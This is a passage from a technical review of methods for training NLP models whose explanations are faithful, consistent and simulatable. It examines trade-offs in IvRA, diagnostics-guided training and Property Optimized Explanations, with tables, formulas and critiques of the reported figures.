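| Consistency | 0.0001, 0.25 | 80.74% (−14%) | 0.258 (−21%) | 0.097 (−506%) | 0.430 |

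Each row of the table appears to describe several models trained at the same setting. The best score in each column is identical to that of a separately trained specialist in the main Llama-2 results: the Softmax specialist for comprehensiveness and the Sparsemax specialist for each of the other three columns. The high simulatability and low consistency in the first row therefore probably belong to different models, and the table doesn't show whether a simulatable model can also be consistent.

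A model trained only for sufficiency, using the learning rate that works best for simulatability, has a relative gain of −1,056% against a properly tuned one. A combined model gets only one learning rate, so it would show negative gains even if its losses never interfered with each other. Xie and colleagues give no learning rate for the combined models and don't mention a separate search for them. The mixed results in the main paper are for ELECTRA, so the exact percentages won't carry over, but there is no obvious reason for the problem to disappear in a smaller model.

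Consistency and simulatability also conflict less than the best settings for each suggest. An initial rate of 0.0001 with no decay gives a consistency of 0.428 and a simulatability of 89.13%, compared with 0.430 and 80.74% at the setting with the best consistency.

Even the preference for a faster rate in consistency training is uncertain. At the slowest initial rate and strongest decay, consistency is 0.329 and simulatability is 93.04%. With the search's error of about ±0.11, 0.329 would be hard to distinguish from 0.430, but the main results give the same 0.430 score an error of only ±0.008. One table is said to give standard deviations and the other standard errors, but converting between them over five runs would only reduce 0.108 to 0.048, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.

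In other work, changing the training settings has changed whether an Average Relative Gain was positive or negative. *Learning to Initialize* (2023), which studies how training on some language tasks helps a model learn others, searches over two learning rates and the number of training steps. The same method had a gain of 10.14% with the best combination and −16.21% with the worst.

### Loss weights

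Xie and colleagues don't report how they weighted the losses in the combined runs, or whether they tuned the weights. If they just added the losses, the balance between them was accidental, because equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. The consistency loss is especially hard to weight because it shrinks when the model's representations spread out, so the same weight can affect one model much more than another.

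Each combination is therefore a single point, which can't show the shape of a Pareto front. A combined model might have done much worse on comprehensiveness because the two criteria conflict, or because its comprehensiveness loss was too small to have much influence. A sweep over the weights would help to separate these explanations, but four losses have three independent ratios, so trying five values of each would take 125 training runs per dataset, before any repeats with different random seeds. Xie and colleagues also don't mention using any of the methods that adjust training when the gradients of two losses conflict.

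### What Average Relative Gain does to the scores

*CrossFit* (Ye, Lin and Ren, 2021) introduced Average Relative Gain for a different problem, which was whether training a model on many language tasks would help it learn new ones from a few examples. The new tasks had different metrics, so averaging the raw scores made no sense. In the paper's example, one task improves from 50% to 70%, a relative gain of 40%, and another falls from 40% to 30%, a relative gain of −25%. The average is 7.5%.

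Ye and colleagues measured gains relative to a model that had skipped the extra training, so a positive gain meant that the training had helped. All four of their training methods had positive gains, from 4.69% to 35.06%, on all eight of their ways of splitting the tasks. Xie and colleagues kept the formula but used a specialist model as the reference, which makes zero close to the best possible result. Ye and colleagues used the measure only for high-level comparison and analysed absolute scores alongside it.

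Relative gain exaggerates changes in small numbers. A rise in sufficiency on IMDb from 0.040 to 0.080 would count as a 100% loss, although 0.080 is still much better than the 0.130 of the best method without learned weights. A fall in simulatability on IMDb from 0.944 to 0.916 would count as a 3% loss, although it would eliminate IvRA's lead over plain last-layer attention. The measure also treats zero as the bottom of every scale, but a student that guessed would still match the teacher on about half of IMDb reviews, so explanations can affect a much narrower part of the simulatability scale than the percentages imply.

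*Breaking Barriers* (2025), which studies whether gains from reinforcement learning carry over to unfamiliar subject areas, reports the same results as both accuracy and relative gains. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar areas looks larger in relative gains.

For IvRA, the specialists' published scores are enough to calculate the measure's sensitivity. The table shows averages over IMDb, SNLI and SQuAD for the Sparsemax specialists.

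| Criterion | Gain if every score worsens by 0.04 | Rough uncertainty from the specialists' own errors | Gain at which a model only matches last-layer attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | −4% | ±1% | −4% |
| Comprehensiveness | −21% | ±30% | −72% |
| Sufficiency | −42% | ±26% | −164% |
| Consistency | −12% | ±10% | −36% |

The same change of 0.04 looks about ten times as bad for sufficiency as for simulatability. For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the uncertainty is so large that a moderate loss could be noise, even before including the combined model's own error. The datasets also influence the averages very unequally. Nearly 80% of the first figure for sufficiency comes from IMDb, where the specialist's score is close to zero.

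These problems matter most in comparisons between criteria, such as the claim that sufficiency suffers more than simulatability. Comparisons within a criterion are safer because every combined model has the same reference. The finding that consistency training hurts the other criteria most rests on comparisons within each criterion, so the use of percentages alone is unlikely to explain it.

### Compared with no interpretability training

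The last column of the table shows whether a combined model is still better than a model with no interpretability training. A combined model with a gain of −20% on every criterion would be far worse than last-layer attention on simulatability. On average over the three datasets, it would still be better on the other three criteria, and it would keep most of the specialist's lead on comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

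A heatmap full of negative gains could therefore mean either of two things. The combined model may have lost a little of each specialist's advantage but still be clearly better than the ordinary model, or it may be worse than the ordinary model on some criteria. Only the second would give a designer good reason to abandon combined training. Xie and colleagues compare their specialists with untrained attention, but they report no such comparison for the combined models.

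Even a direct comparison of comprehensiveness and sufficiency with untrained attention would need care, because every combination of losses produces a different model. Edin and colleagues list the work of Xie and colleagues among the eleven studies that compare raw scores across models. They recommend normalising the scores even when two models differ only in their random seed. In their own tests, they ranked models by raw and by normalised scores and measured how well the two rankings agreed (1 means an identical order). For IMDb the agreement was 0.93 on comprehensiveness and 0.72 on sufficiency, and for SNLI it was 0.71 and 1.0. Those models differed more from each other than IvRA's variants do, so the effect on IvRA could be smaller. Normalising is practical for models of this size, since a 100-word text took about a minute on one high-end graphics processor.

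### What the losses cost in accuracy

The effect on accuracy is easier to interpret, because Xie and colleagues give it in percentage points and compare it with an ordinary ELECTRA model, which scores 95.4% on IMDb, 91.2% on SNLI and 89.9% on SQuAD. The table shows how many points each version of IvRA falls below these scores. For versions that combine losses, the brackets give the average drop when each of those losses is used alone.

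| Losses switched on | IMDb | SNLI | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Comprehensiveness | 2.3 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Sufficiency | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Consistency | 7.8 | 6.5 | 10.4 |
| Simulatability + comprehensiveness | 1.8 (1.4) | 2.5 (2.6) | 1.2 (1.4) |
| Simulatability + sufficiency | 0.2 (0.3) | 1.2 (1.2) | 0.7 (0.7) |
| Comprehensiveness + sufficiency | 1.1 (1.3) | 2.8 (2.3) | 1.1 (1.2) |
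| Simulatability + consistency | 5.4 (4.1) | 4.4 (4.0) | 8.7 (5.7) |
| Comprehensiveness + consistency | 6.6 (5.1) | 5.3 (5.1) | 7.9 (6.2) |
| Sufficiency + consistency | 4.3 (4.0) | 3.5 (3.7) | 7.1 (5.5) |
| All four | 3.6 (2.7) | 2.7 (3.1) | 6.8 (3.4) |

Xie and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as generally minor except where consistency is involved. Consistency training lowers accuracy by 6 to 10 points on all three datasets. On IMDb, it raises the share of wrong answers from 4.6% to 12.4%. They give no error ranges, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, but drops this large on all three datasets are unlikely to be due to chance.

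The drops in accuracy from the individual losses are not additive. On IMDb, training for simulatability and consistency together lowers accuracy by 5.4 points, while their separate drops sum to 8.2. On every dataset, adding any other loss to the consistency loss makes the model more accurate than using the consistency loss alone. The model trained with all four losses is more accurate than any model trained with a pair that includes consistency.

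The simplest explanation is dilution. If the interpretability losses share a fixed total weight, adding a second loss halves the weight on consistency, and adding three cuts it to a quarter. If the drop in performance is also proportional to weight, each combination should produce the average of the drops its losses cause separately, which is the figure in brackets. For pairs without consistency, every result is within half a point of this average. For pairs with consistency, eight of the nine drops are larger than the average, by as much as 3 points, and the full set's drop on SQuAD is twice the predicted size. The consistency loss seems to have more than an even share of the influence, perhaps because it is numerically larger.

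Dilution of this kind can't happen if Xie and colleagues simply added the losses together, because the weight on consistency would stay the same relative to the ordinary loss for correct answers, however many other losses they added. The recovery in accuracy would then need another cause, which could be the added losses themselves. The sufficiency loss, for example, rewards the model for being confident in its answer from a few highlighted words, which requires highlights that carry information, so it could undo some of the harm that consistency training does. Adding sufficiency does reduce the accuracy lost to consistency training the most on all three datasets, but sufficiency also lowers accuracy the least when used alone, so dilution would produce the same order.

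Training for consistency alone, with half and then a quarter of the original weight, would be a simple control to separate the two explanations. If accuracy recovered as much as in the combined models, dilution would be enough to explain the recovery. The same runs would show how much consistency falls when its weight is reduced, and so how much of the combined models' deficit in consistency is due to dilution.

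### Is consistency itself the problem?

Xie and colleagues suggest that consistency training lowers accuracy because finding similar elements in similar inputs is not directly connected to getting the answer right. Their consistency loss is lowest when every input gets the same explanation, which is another reason to expect accuracy to fall.

If a model has moved most of the way to that minimum, its highlighted words carry little information about the particular text. Removing them does little more harm than removing random words, so comprehensiveness is poor. Keeping only them preserves little of the evidence, so sufficiency is poor too. A student can learn almost nothing from such explanations. Accuracy may also suffer if the model lowers the loss by spreading out its representations, since it makes its predictions from them. Consistency training would then harm everything else, as the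 experiment found, even if consistency in the ordinary sense did not conflict with the other criteria.

Two findings give this explanation some indirect support. The consistency specialist's highlights agree with human annotations no better than chance, and its learned weights transfer poorly. When Xie and colleagues applied Llama-2 models trained on IMDb and SNLI to other datasets for the same two tasks, the weights learned for simulatability transferred best, followed by those for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, with consistency last. They suspect this is because texts differ too much in meaning between datasets. Either explanation would fit the results, and testing a different consistency loss could help decide between them. Diagnostics-guided training, covered in the next section, has the opposite effect on accuracy.

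The evidence that simulatability and sufficiency are compatible is stronger, because it doesn't come from the heatmap alone. Both do better with Sparsemax than with Softmax, both produce highlights close to those of human annotators, and training for both lowers accuracy by no more than 1.2 points on any dataset. Xie and colleagues think that both benefit from concise explanations. In line with this, the Sparsemax version generally gives substantial weight to fewer words when they train it for sufficiency than when they train it for comprehensiveness. The combination also does well even though the two criteria work best with different learning rates, at least in Llama-2, so with better tuning it might come even closer to the models trained for each criterion alone.

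### Work since 2024

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no replication of the mixed-criteria experiment, either in its original form or with tuned weights or normalised scores. Research has largely moved on to models that explain themselves in words, and these studies also often omit the comparison between criteria. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training generally made such explanations more faithful across classification tasks, but leaves the effect on simulatability to future work. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* is more encouraging because its single training method improves both simulatability and how well a monitor can detect what influenced the model's answer.

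In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) still describes it as challenging to produce explanations that satisfy several quality criteria at once. One study in the thesis examines how two kinds of faithfulness interact when researchers optimise a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer.

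## Diagnostics-guided training: faithfulness, consistency and confidence in one model

Training for consistency made IvRA's models 6 to 10 points less accurate. Three years earlier, a different consistency loss was associated with a small rise in accuracy in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2021). Atanasova and colleagues trained one model to classify texts and select the sentences that explain its answer. They added objectives for faithfulness, consistency and confidence indication, which is how well the explanation reveals the model's confidence. They left out simulatability because it requires training a second model.

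Training a model for faithfulness, consistency and confidence at once did not reduce its agreement with human annotators. Atanasova and colleagues measured each property only in the model trained for that property alone, so it is unknown whether a model trained for all three retains them.

### How the model selects sentences

The model is BERT, a small transformer from 2018. The three datasets come from the benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues and include evidence marked by humans. The model judges whether a document supports or refutes a claim in FEVER, whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct in MultiRC, and whether a film review is positive or negative in Movies.

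BERT reads the whole text at once, with one marker at the start of the input and another before each sentence. The model uses its representation of the first marker to compute label probabilities, and its representation of each sentence's marker to score that sentence. It multiplies the label probabilities by the sentence scores to get its final prediction. The model is trained with two standard losses, one for the correct label and one for the sentences that people selected.

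Atanasova and colleagues describe this as extracting an explanation and then predicting the label from it. But unlike a strict select-then-predict model, this model isn't faithful by construction. Every marker's representation draws on the whole text, so a sentence with a low score can still influence the label.

### The three added objectives

For faithfulness, the model samples a set of sentences, including each with a probability equal to its score. It then predicts the label twice more, once from the selected sentences alone and once from the rest. The reward is:

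reward = (labels kept on the selected sentences) − (labels kept on the rest) − |share of sentences selected − λ|

The first two terms correspond to sufficiency and comprehensiveness, except that they count only changed labels, not changes in confidence. Gradients can't pass through the sampling step, so Atanasova and colleagues use REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes high-reward selections more probable. Unlike the faithfulness losses in UNIREX and IvRA, this gives the model a direct but noisy signal about which sentences to select.

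The target share λ is questionable. Atanasova and colleagues tried 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and chose 0.5, but the human rationales make up only 20% of the text in FEVER, 17% in MultiRC and 9% in Movies. Suppose two of ten sentences determine the label and the other eight are irrelevant. Selecting only those two earns 1 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.7, and adding three irrelevant sentences raises the reward to 1. The reward therefore favors selecting more text than the human annotators marked, even though the model is also trained to match their annotations.

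For consistency, the model reads a second copy of the text with a few random words masked. If p is the list of sentence scores for the original and p′ the list for the masked copy, then:

consistency loss = |p − p′|

Atanasova and colleagues mask 10 words in FEVER and MultiRC, about 3% of an average text. For Movies they report masking 1 word, about 0.1% of a review, but 1 is not among the values they list as tested, so it could be a misprint for 10. They chose the absolute rather than the squared difference because the masked words sometimes include an important one, in which case the explanation should change.

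For confidence indication, a small extra layer predicts the model's confidence from the maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation of the sentence scores. The loss is the gap between predicted and actual confidence. The model can reduce this gap by making its sentence scores more informative or by changing its confidence. Atanasova and colleagues report changes in confidence as a side effect.

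They add all these terms to the two ordinary losses without any weights.

### The ablation

The table gives means and standard deviations over three training runs with different random seeds. Explanation F1 measures agreement with the sentences people marked. Joint accuracy counts an answer as correct only if the model also found the whole explanation.

| Dataset | Objectives added | Label F1 | Explanation F1 | Joint accuracy |
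|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | None | 89.3 ± 0.4 | 93.9 ± 0.1 | 80.1 ± 0.4 |
| | Consistency | 89.7 ± 0.5 | 94.4 ± 0.0 | 80.8 ± 0.5 |
| | Faithfulness | 89.5 ± 0.4 | 93.3 ± 0.2 | 75.4 ± 0.3 |
| | Confidence | 87.9 ± 1.0 | 93.8 ± 0.1 | 78.5 ± 0.9 |
| | All three | 89.6 ± 0.1 | 94.3 ± 0.1 | 80.9 ± 0.1 |
| MultiRC | None | 71.0 ± 0.3 | 78.3 ± 0.1 | 16.2 ± 0.4 |
| | Consistency | 71.7 ± 0.6 | 79.4 ± 0.5 | 19.3 ± 0.4 |
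| | Faithfulness | 71.0 ± 0.4 | 78.6 ± 0.1 | 16.1 ± 0.5 |
| | Confidence | 70.6 ± 0.7 | 78.1 ± 0.5 | 16.5 ± 1.0 |
| | All three | 70.5 ± 1.6 | 79.6 ± 0.7 | 18.8 ± 1.6 |
| Movies | None | 87.4 ± 0.4 | 73.8 ± 0.5 | 59.4 ± 0.6 |
| | Consistency | 90.0 ± 0.7 | 74.0 ± 0.8 | 60.8 ± 1.7 |
| | Faithfulness | 89.1 ± 0.6 | 74.9 ± 1.1 | 62.6 ± 1.6 |
| | Confidence | 89.9 ± 0.7 | 74.3 ± 1.0 | 60.1 ± 2.6 |
| | All three | 89.9 ± 0.7 | 74.4 ± 1.0 | 60.3 ± 2.2 |

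The paper's text credits consistency with the largest improvement in explanations on every dataset, "up to 2.5 F1 points". But in the table, consistency raises explanation F1 by 0.5, 1.1 and 0.2 points, and faithfulness raises it by more on Movies. The 2.5 was probably meant to describe *label* F1 on Movies, where the gain is 2.6 and the paper reports it as 2.5 a few paragraphs later. The AAAI 2022 version has the same numbers and claim.

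Consistency helps most clearly on MultiRC, where joint accuracy rises from 16.2% to 19.3%. In one example, the question is which colours appear in a picture a girl drew. The baseline selects three sentences, and the consistency model drops the one that mentions no colour.

The clearest harm comes from training for faithfulness on FEVER, which lowers joint accuracy by 4.7 points but leaves label accuracy unchanged. Atanasova and colleagues point out that FEVER documents often contain several acceptable explanations. If two sentences each refute the claim, the evaluation accepts either one, but the reward favours selecting both, because the model could still predict the label from whichever one was left out.

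With all three objectives, joint accuracy on FEVER returns to 80.9%. The other objectives may have corrected the loss in accuracy, or they may have been so much larger than the faithfulness reward in the unweighted sum that it had little effect. The reported changes in sentence scores after masking average between 1.7 and 7.8 per text, while the confidence loss cannot exceed about 1. If the training loss uses the same scale, consistency probably dominated. The combined model does closely resemble the consistency model on FEVER and MultiRC. Testing the objectives in pairs might have distinguished the two explanations, but Atanasova and colleagues did not do this.

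### What each objective did to its own property

On unseen texts, each objective improved the property it targeted. The table lists the baseline figure first, then the figure for the model trained with the relevant objective.

| Measure | FEVER | MultiRC | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label kept on the selected sentences alone (higher is better) | 85.1% → 97.4% | 81.7% → 82.3% | 94.8% → 96.6% |
| Label kept on the remaining sentences (lower is better) | 85.1% → 83.6% | 69.2% → 67.0% | 92.2% → 91.3% |
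| Change in sentence scores after masking (lower is better) | 3.68 → 2.56 | 7.83 → 3.01 | 2.34 → 1.72 |
| Gap between the model's confidence and its top sentence's score (lower is better) | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.04 | 0.12 → 0.05 |

Consistency training cut the change in sentence scores by 26% to 62%. The gains in faithfulness were mostly small, except for the first gain on FEVER, where the baseline had kept its label as often on the sentences it rejected as on those it selected. Its explanations were therefore a poor guide to what the label depended on. Even after faithfulness training, removing the selected sentences left the label unchanged in 84% of FEVER cases and 91% of Movies cases.

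Part of the reason on FEVER is that the model can often guess the label from the claim alone, and an objective that improves the choice of evidence can do little for predictions that barely depend on evidence. The baseline was right 75.7% of the time without the document and 89.4% with it. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a different setup, with 99% accuracy from the claim text and 44% from the evidence alone.

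Atanasova and colleagues conclude that their objectives, particularly consistency and confidence, make the model rely more on the document. Their evidence for consistency on FEVER is that label F1 from the claim alone fell from 75.6 to 68.2, but accuracy on the same test barely changed, from 75.7% to 75.6%. F1 here is averaged over the two labels, so it can drop when a model starts to predict one label more often, even if it gets as many answers right. The MultiRC results support the conclusion better, since accuracy without the passage fell by 2.2 points with consistency and by 3.4 with confidence.

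### Training without human rationales

Every model in the ablation also learned from the human annotations, which could explain why agreement with them held up. Atanasova and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without the loss that trains on those annotations. The table gives explanation F1.

| Objectives | FEVER | MultiRC | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationales only | 93.9 ± 0.1 | 78.3 ± 0.1 | 73.8 ± 0.5 |
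| Neither rationales nor added objectives | 56.1 ± 0.4 | 34.8 ± 7.6 | 50.0 ± 1.8 |
| Consistency only | 46.9 ± 0.4 | 38.1 ± 3.2 | 63.8 ± 1.2 |
| Faithfulness only | 51.6 ± 0.3 | 24.4 ± 5.2 | 64.6 ± 0.4 |
| Confidence only | 57.5 ± 0.4 | 25.4 ± 3.4 | 60.0 ± 1.6 |
| All three | 57.3 ± 0.2 | 37.4 ± 6.4 | 63.6 ± 0.3 |

The objectives helped a good deal on Movies but hardly at all on the other two datasets. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that processing the whole text at once spreads information across all the sentences, so without annotations there is little to steer the model toward any particular one. They conclude that a model needs human rationales to base its predictions on the right evidence.

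These scores don't show whether the explanations were unfaithful. If a model guesses from the claim instead of using the evidence, a faithful explanation of its prediction would agree poorly with the annotators. Measuring faithfulness in these models would have shown whether the objectives had failed or the explanations had accurately revealed the model's reliance on the claim, but the paper reports only agreement.

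### The missing measurements

The same omission limits the main ablation. It has five versions of the model and three properties, so a full comparison would need 15 scores per dataset. Atanasova and colleagues report six. For each property, they give scores for the baseline and the model trained for that property alone. They don't report faithfulness for the consistency model, consistency for the faithfulness model, or any of the three properties for the model trained on all of them.

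The study therefore shows that the objectives can be combined without losing agreement with people, but not whether each objective remains as effective in combination. On FEVER, for example, the combined model might keep its label on the selected sentences 97% of the time, like the model trained only for faithfulness, or 85% of the time, like the baseline. The first result would be good evidence against a trade-off, while the second would mean that the faithfulness objective had stopped working. Further tests of the trained models could fill in the missing results without any new training.

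Agreement with people can't replace these scores. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained image classifiers on pictures with planted shortcuts, such as a coloured square that usually indicated the class. Objectives that constrained the explanation raised its overlap with the object by up to 14 points on average. But they raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on images where the shortcut no longer worked, and greater overlap did not reliably improve faithfulness. A model trained with four objectives together often lost the strongest effects of the individual ones. Dembinsky and colleagues had tuned the weights separately and did not retune them for the combination, so better weights might have preserved more of these effects.

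One of the missing comparisons now exists for images. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain-scan classifier to give matching heatmaps for a scan and a transformed copy, and then measured faithfulness. One score improved (0.73 to 0.78, where higher is better), another worsened (0.36 to 0.41, where lower is better) and a third stayed at 0.57. The differences are small and come from a single random seed, so they give no clear sign that training for consistency helps or harms faithfulness. Akter and colleagues also did not quantify consistency, the property they had trained for.

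### Why consistency did not lower accuracy

The accuracy gain from the consistency objective is uncertain. Label F1 rose by 0.4 points on FEVER, 0.7 on MultiRC and 2.6 on Movies. The Movies test set has 200 reviews, so 2.6 points is about five reviews. The faithfulness and confidence objectives also raised F1 on Movies, by 1.7 and 2.5 points. In earlier work, an ordinary BERT classifier that gives no explanations had scored 90.1 on Movies, so the consistency model, at 90.0, only recovered what the baseline had lost relative to that classifier. Xie and colleagues measured their accuracy losses against an ordinary classifier, which is a stricter comparison. Even by that comparison, the consistency model of Atanasova and colleagues is at most half a point behind, and it is 4.4 points ahead on MultiRC.

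The difference between the two losses is a good reason for this. IvRA's loss grows with any difference between the explanations of two texts, so it penalises a model even when the model correctly locates their evidence in different places. The masked-copy loss compares two versions of one text, so a model can bring it close to zero and still explain every text differently. The two versions nearly always have the same label and evidence, and each word has only about a 3% chance of being masked in FEVER and MultiRC, so the model seldom has to choose between a consistent explanation and an accurate one.

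The masked copy also works much like data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of the data so that it doesn't depend on accidental details. Because the sentence scores feed into the label, steadier scores also make the predictions steadier. On MultiRC, masking changed the model's confidence by an average of 0.09 before consistency training and 0.05 after. In *Augmentation-induced Consistency Regularization for Classification*, Wu, Si and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea directly to predictions. They penalised disagreement between two altered versions of each sample and found that image and audio classifiers generalised better.

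The gains are largest on Movies, which has 1,600 training reviews, and smallest on FEVER, which has about 98,000 claims. This fits augmentation, which should help most where training data are scarce. But if the model masked only one word per review on Movies, augmentation can hardly explain the gain there. A weak baseline is at least as likely an explanation, since all the objectives helped on Movies.

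Comparing masked copies only partly removes the flaw in IvRA's loss. A model that gave every sentence the same score in every text would still have a consistency loss of zero. The human annotations prevent this because such a model would match them badly. Without the annotations, consistency training lowered explanation F1 on FEVER from 56.1 to 46.9, which a drift towards uniform scores could explain, but it raised F1 on Movies.

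The loss that Akter and colleagues used rules out the constant solution without needing annotations. It is lower when an image's heatmap is closer to the heatmap of a transformed copy of that image than to those of the other images in the batch. With their settings and 16 images per batch, identical uniform heatmaps would give a loss of about 2.77 per image, while the lowest possible value is about 1.11. Accuracy was 94.9% with this loss and 93.6% without it. Akter and colleagues do not interpret the difference as an improvement, but there is no sign of the large drop seen in IvRA.

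These studies also differ in their models, tasks and use of annotations, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the loss. Training IvRA's attention module on masked copies, with everything else unchanged, would isolate it.

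## Property-optimised explanations: why a fixed model forces a choice

In the experiments on IvRA and diagnostics-guided training, the model and its explanations changed together, so a lower score could reflect a change in either. If the model is fixed, only the explanations can change the score. Under some definitions of faithfulness and consistency, researchers can then calculate the best possible explanations exactly. Any conflict that remains is unavoidable for that model and those definitions.

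*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük et al., 2024) takes this approach with a method called Property Optimized Explanations (POE). Most attribution methods follow a procedure, such as averaging gradients, and the properties of the result are a by-product. POE instead solves for the attribution scores that minimise a weighted sum of losses, with weights set by the user.

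### The four losses

For each input n, let w_n be the list of attribution scores and g_n the model's gradient, with one entry for each feature of the input. The losses are:

faithfulness loss = sum over inputs of ‖w_n − g_n‖²

robustness loss = sum over pairs of inputs of s_nm × ‖w_n − w_m‖²

smoothness loss = sum over inputs and pairs of features of t_jk × (w_nj − w_nk)²

complexity loss = sum over inputs and features of |w_nj|

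Here s_nm is the similarity of two inputs, and t_jk is the similarity of two features, such as neighbouring pixels. Robustness is similar to consistency in IvRA, except that POE compares the inputs themselves and IvRA compares the model's internal representations of them. As in IvRA, the robustness loss is zero if every input gets the same explanation. The faithfulness loss prevents this if it has enough weight.

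Tadesse and colleagues state that no explanation can be best on all four properties unless the model is linear, meaning that its gradient is the same everywhere. If the model is linear, an explanation can be both faithful and robust, but not necessarily best on all four properties. For example, the faithful explanation of the linear function 3a + b gives a score of 3 to a and 1 to b for every input. Its robustness loss is zero, but its complexity loss is 4 per input, and its smoothness loss is positive if a and b count as similar features. All four losses reach zero only if the model's output is constant.

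### Two similar inputs with different gradients

The smallest case of the conflict has one feature and two similar inputs, where the model's gradients are 3 and 1. Let e₁ and e₂ be the scores in the two explanations, and let L be the weight on robustness. The quantity to minimise is:

(e₁ − 3)² + (e₂ − 1)² + L(e₁ − e₂)²

At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to e₁ and e₂ are both zero:

(e₁ − 3) + L(e₁ − e₂) = 0

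(e₂ − 1) − L(e₁ − e₂) = 0

Adding the equations gives e₁ + e₂ = 4, so the average explanation always equals the average gradient. Subtracting them gives e₁ − e₂ = 2/(1 + 2L), so a larger L makes the two explanations more similar.

| L | Explanations | Faithfulness loss | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.2 and 1.8 | 1.28 | 0.16 |
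| Approaching infinity | 2 and 2 | 2 | 0 |

No method can avoid this conflict. The distances from 3 to e₁, from e₁ to e₂ and from e₂ to 1 must add up to at least 2. If F is the faithfulness loss and R is the squared difference between e₁ and e₂, then √(2F) + √R ≥ 2 for any pair of explanations. In every row of the table, the left side equals exactly 2. For other gradients, the gap between them replaces the 2, so both losses can be zero only if the gradients are equal.

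In the invented film-review example, no weighting of the losses selected the balanced explanation C. That can't happen here because both losses are convex (bowl-shaped) in the scores, so varying L traces out the whole Pareto front.

The first gains in robustness add relatively little faithfulness loss. Raising L from 0 to 0.5 removes three-quarters of the squared difference and adds 0.5 to the faithfulness loss, whereas removing the last 0.16 of the squared difference adds 0.72. The faithfulness loss from making the explanations identical also shrinks quickly as the gradients get closer. With gradients of 2.1 and 1.9, it would be only 0.02.

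POE has no loss for simulatability, but the same example shows how simulatability could enter the trade-off. Suppose an observer uses the explanation for one input to predict how the model would respond to a small change in the other. The observer's estimate of the gradient is off by 2 with the faithful explanations, but by only 1.2 with explanations of 2.2 and 1.8. Giving up some faithfulness therefore helps an observer who applies an explanation to a different input, and hurts one who applies each explanation only to its own input.

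The result depends on how faithfulness is defined. Tadesse and colleagues offer a second definition, under which multiplying each feature by its score and adding the products should give the model's output. Two inputs with two or more features can nearly always share one list of scores that meets this definition, even if their gradients are very different. The conflict then returns only when there are more inputs than one list of scores can fit.

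### Explaining new inputs with a Gaussian process

If all the inputs are known in advance, POE only has to solve for a finite list of scores. Explaining inputs one at a time is harder, because a robust explanation of a new input has to resemble its neighbours' explanations, which have to resemble those of their own neighbours, and so on.

Tadesse and colleagues solve this with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from noisy measurements by assuming that nearby points have related values. A temperature map can be made this way, with an odd reading from one weather station adjusted towards those of nearby stations. POE treats the model's gradients as the measurements and the explanation function as the unknown function. Tadesse and colleagues prove that, as the number of sampled inputs grows, the most probable function under the Gaussian process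 approaches the one that minimises the weighted sum of the faithfulness, robustness and smoothness losses. They assume no prior knowledge of the average score.

The analogy has a limit that matters for faithfulness, because a weather station can misread the temperature but the gradients are exact. The "noise" that the method smooths away is real model behaviour that the user has chosen to leave out of the explanation.

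In experiments, these explanations quickly approached the ones POE produced when it was given all the inputs in advance. The experiments on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, used 1,000 images to explain and up to 1,000 others as sample points.

### Comparison with SmoothGrad, LIME, AGG and MOFAE

Tadesse and colleagues compared POE with LIME and three other methods. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients, with δ setting the amount of noise. AGG (Decker and colleagues, 2024) searches for the best weighted average of explanations from other methods. MOFAE (Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a genetic algorithm to produce a set of explanations that balance the properties differently. The algorithm repeatedly recombines candidate explanations and keeps the best.

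The main tests used eight simple functions of three variables, such as sums of cubes, sines and exponentials. POE had to win in one sense, because it directly minimised the losses used for scoring, so how the other methods fell short is more informative.

Raising δ is supposed to make SmoothGrad more robust at some cost in faithfulness. It did so for some functions, but for the sum of cubes it reduced faithfulness and left robustness unchanged, and for the exponential function it made both worse. A short calculation explains why:

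| Function of one variable | Gradient | Average gradient after adding noise | Effect on differences between explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin x | cos x | cos x × e^(−δ²/2) | Smaller |
| x³ | 3x² | 3x² + 3δ² | None |
| eˣ | eˣ | eˣ × e^(δ²/2) | Larger |

Averaging smooths out oscillations in a gradient but can't remove a steady trend. For the exponential function, averaging with δ = 1 multiplies every score by 1.65 and every squared difference between scores by 2.72.

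AGG lets the user choose the balance, but it can only mix the explanations it starts with. For the sum of cubes, its starting explanations from SmoothGrad and LIME were worse than necessary, and so were the mixtures. MOFAE often found good explanations, but it left parts of the front empty and didn't let the user choose the balance. For the cubic function with interactions between variables, some of its explanations were not on the front. For small inputs, POE took less than 0.01 seconds per setting, against 0.39 for SmoothGrad, 33 for AGG and 41 for MOFAE. POE, AGG and MOFAE all scale poorly to large inputs.

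These tests used a crude version of robustness, because Tadesse and colleagues treated every pair of inputs as equally similar, however far apart they were. Under that choice, the best explanation of an input is a mixture of its own gradient and the average gradient over all the inputs. Increasing the weight on robustness moves every explanation towards that average, so the front runs from local explanations to a single global one. This is a harsher choice than requiring only similar inputs to have similar explanations.

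### The impossibility theorem

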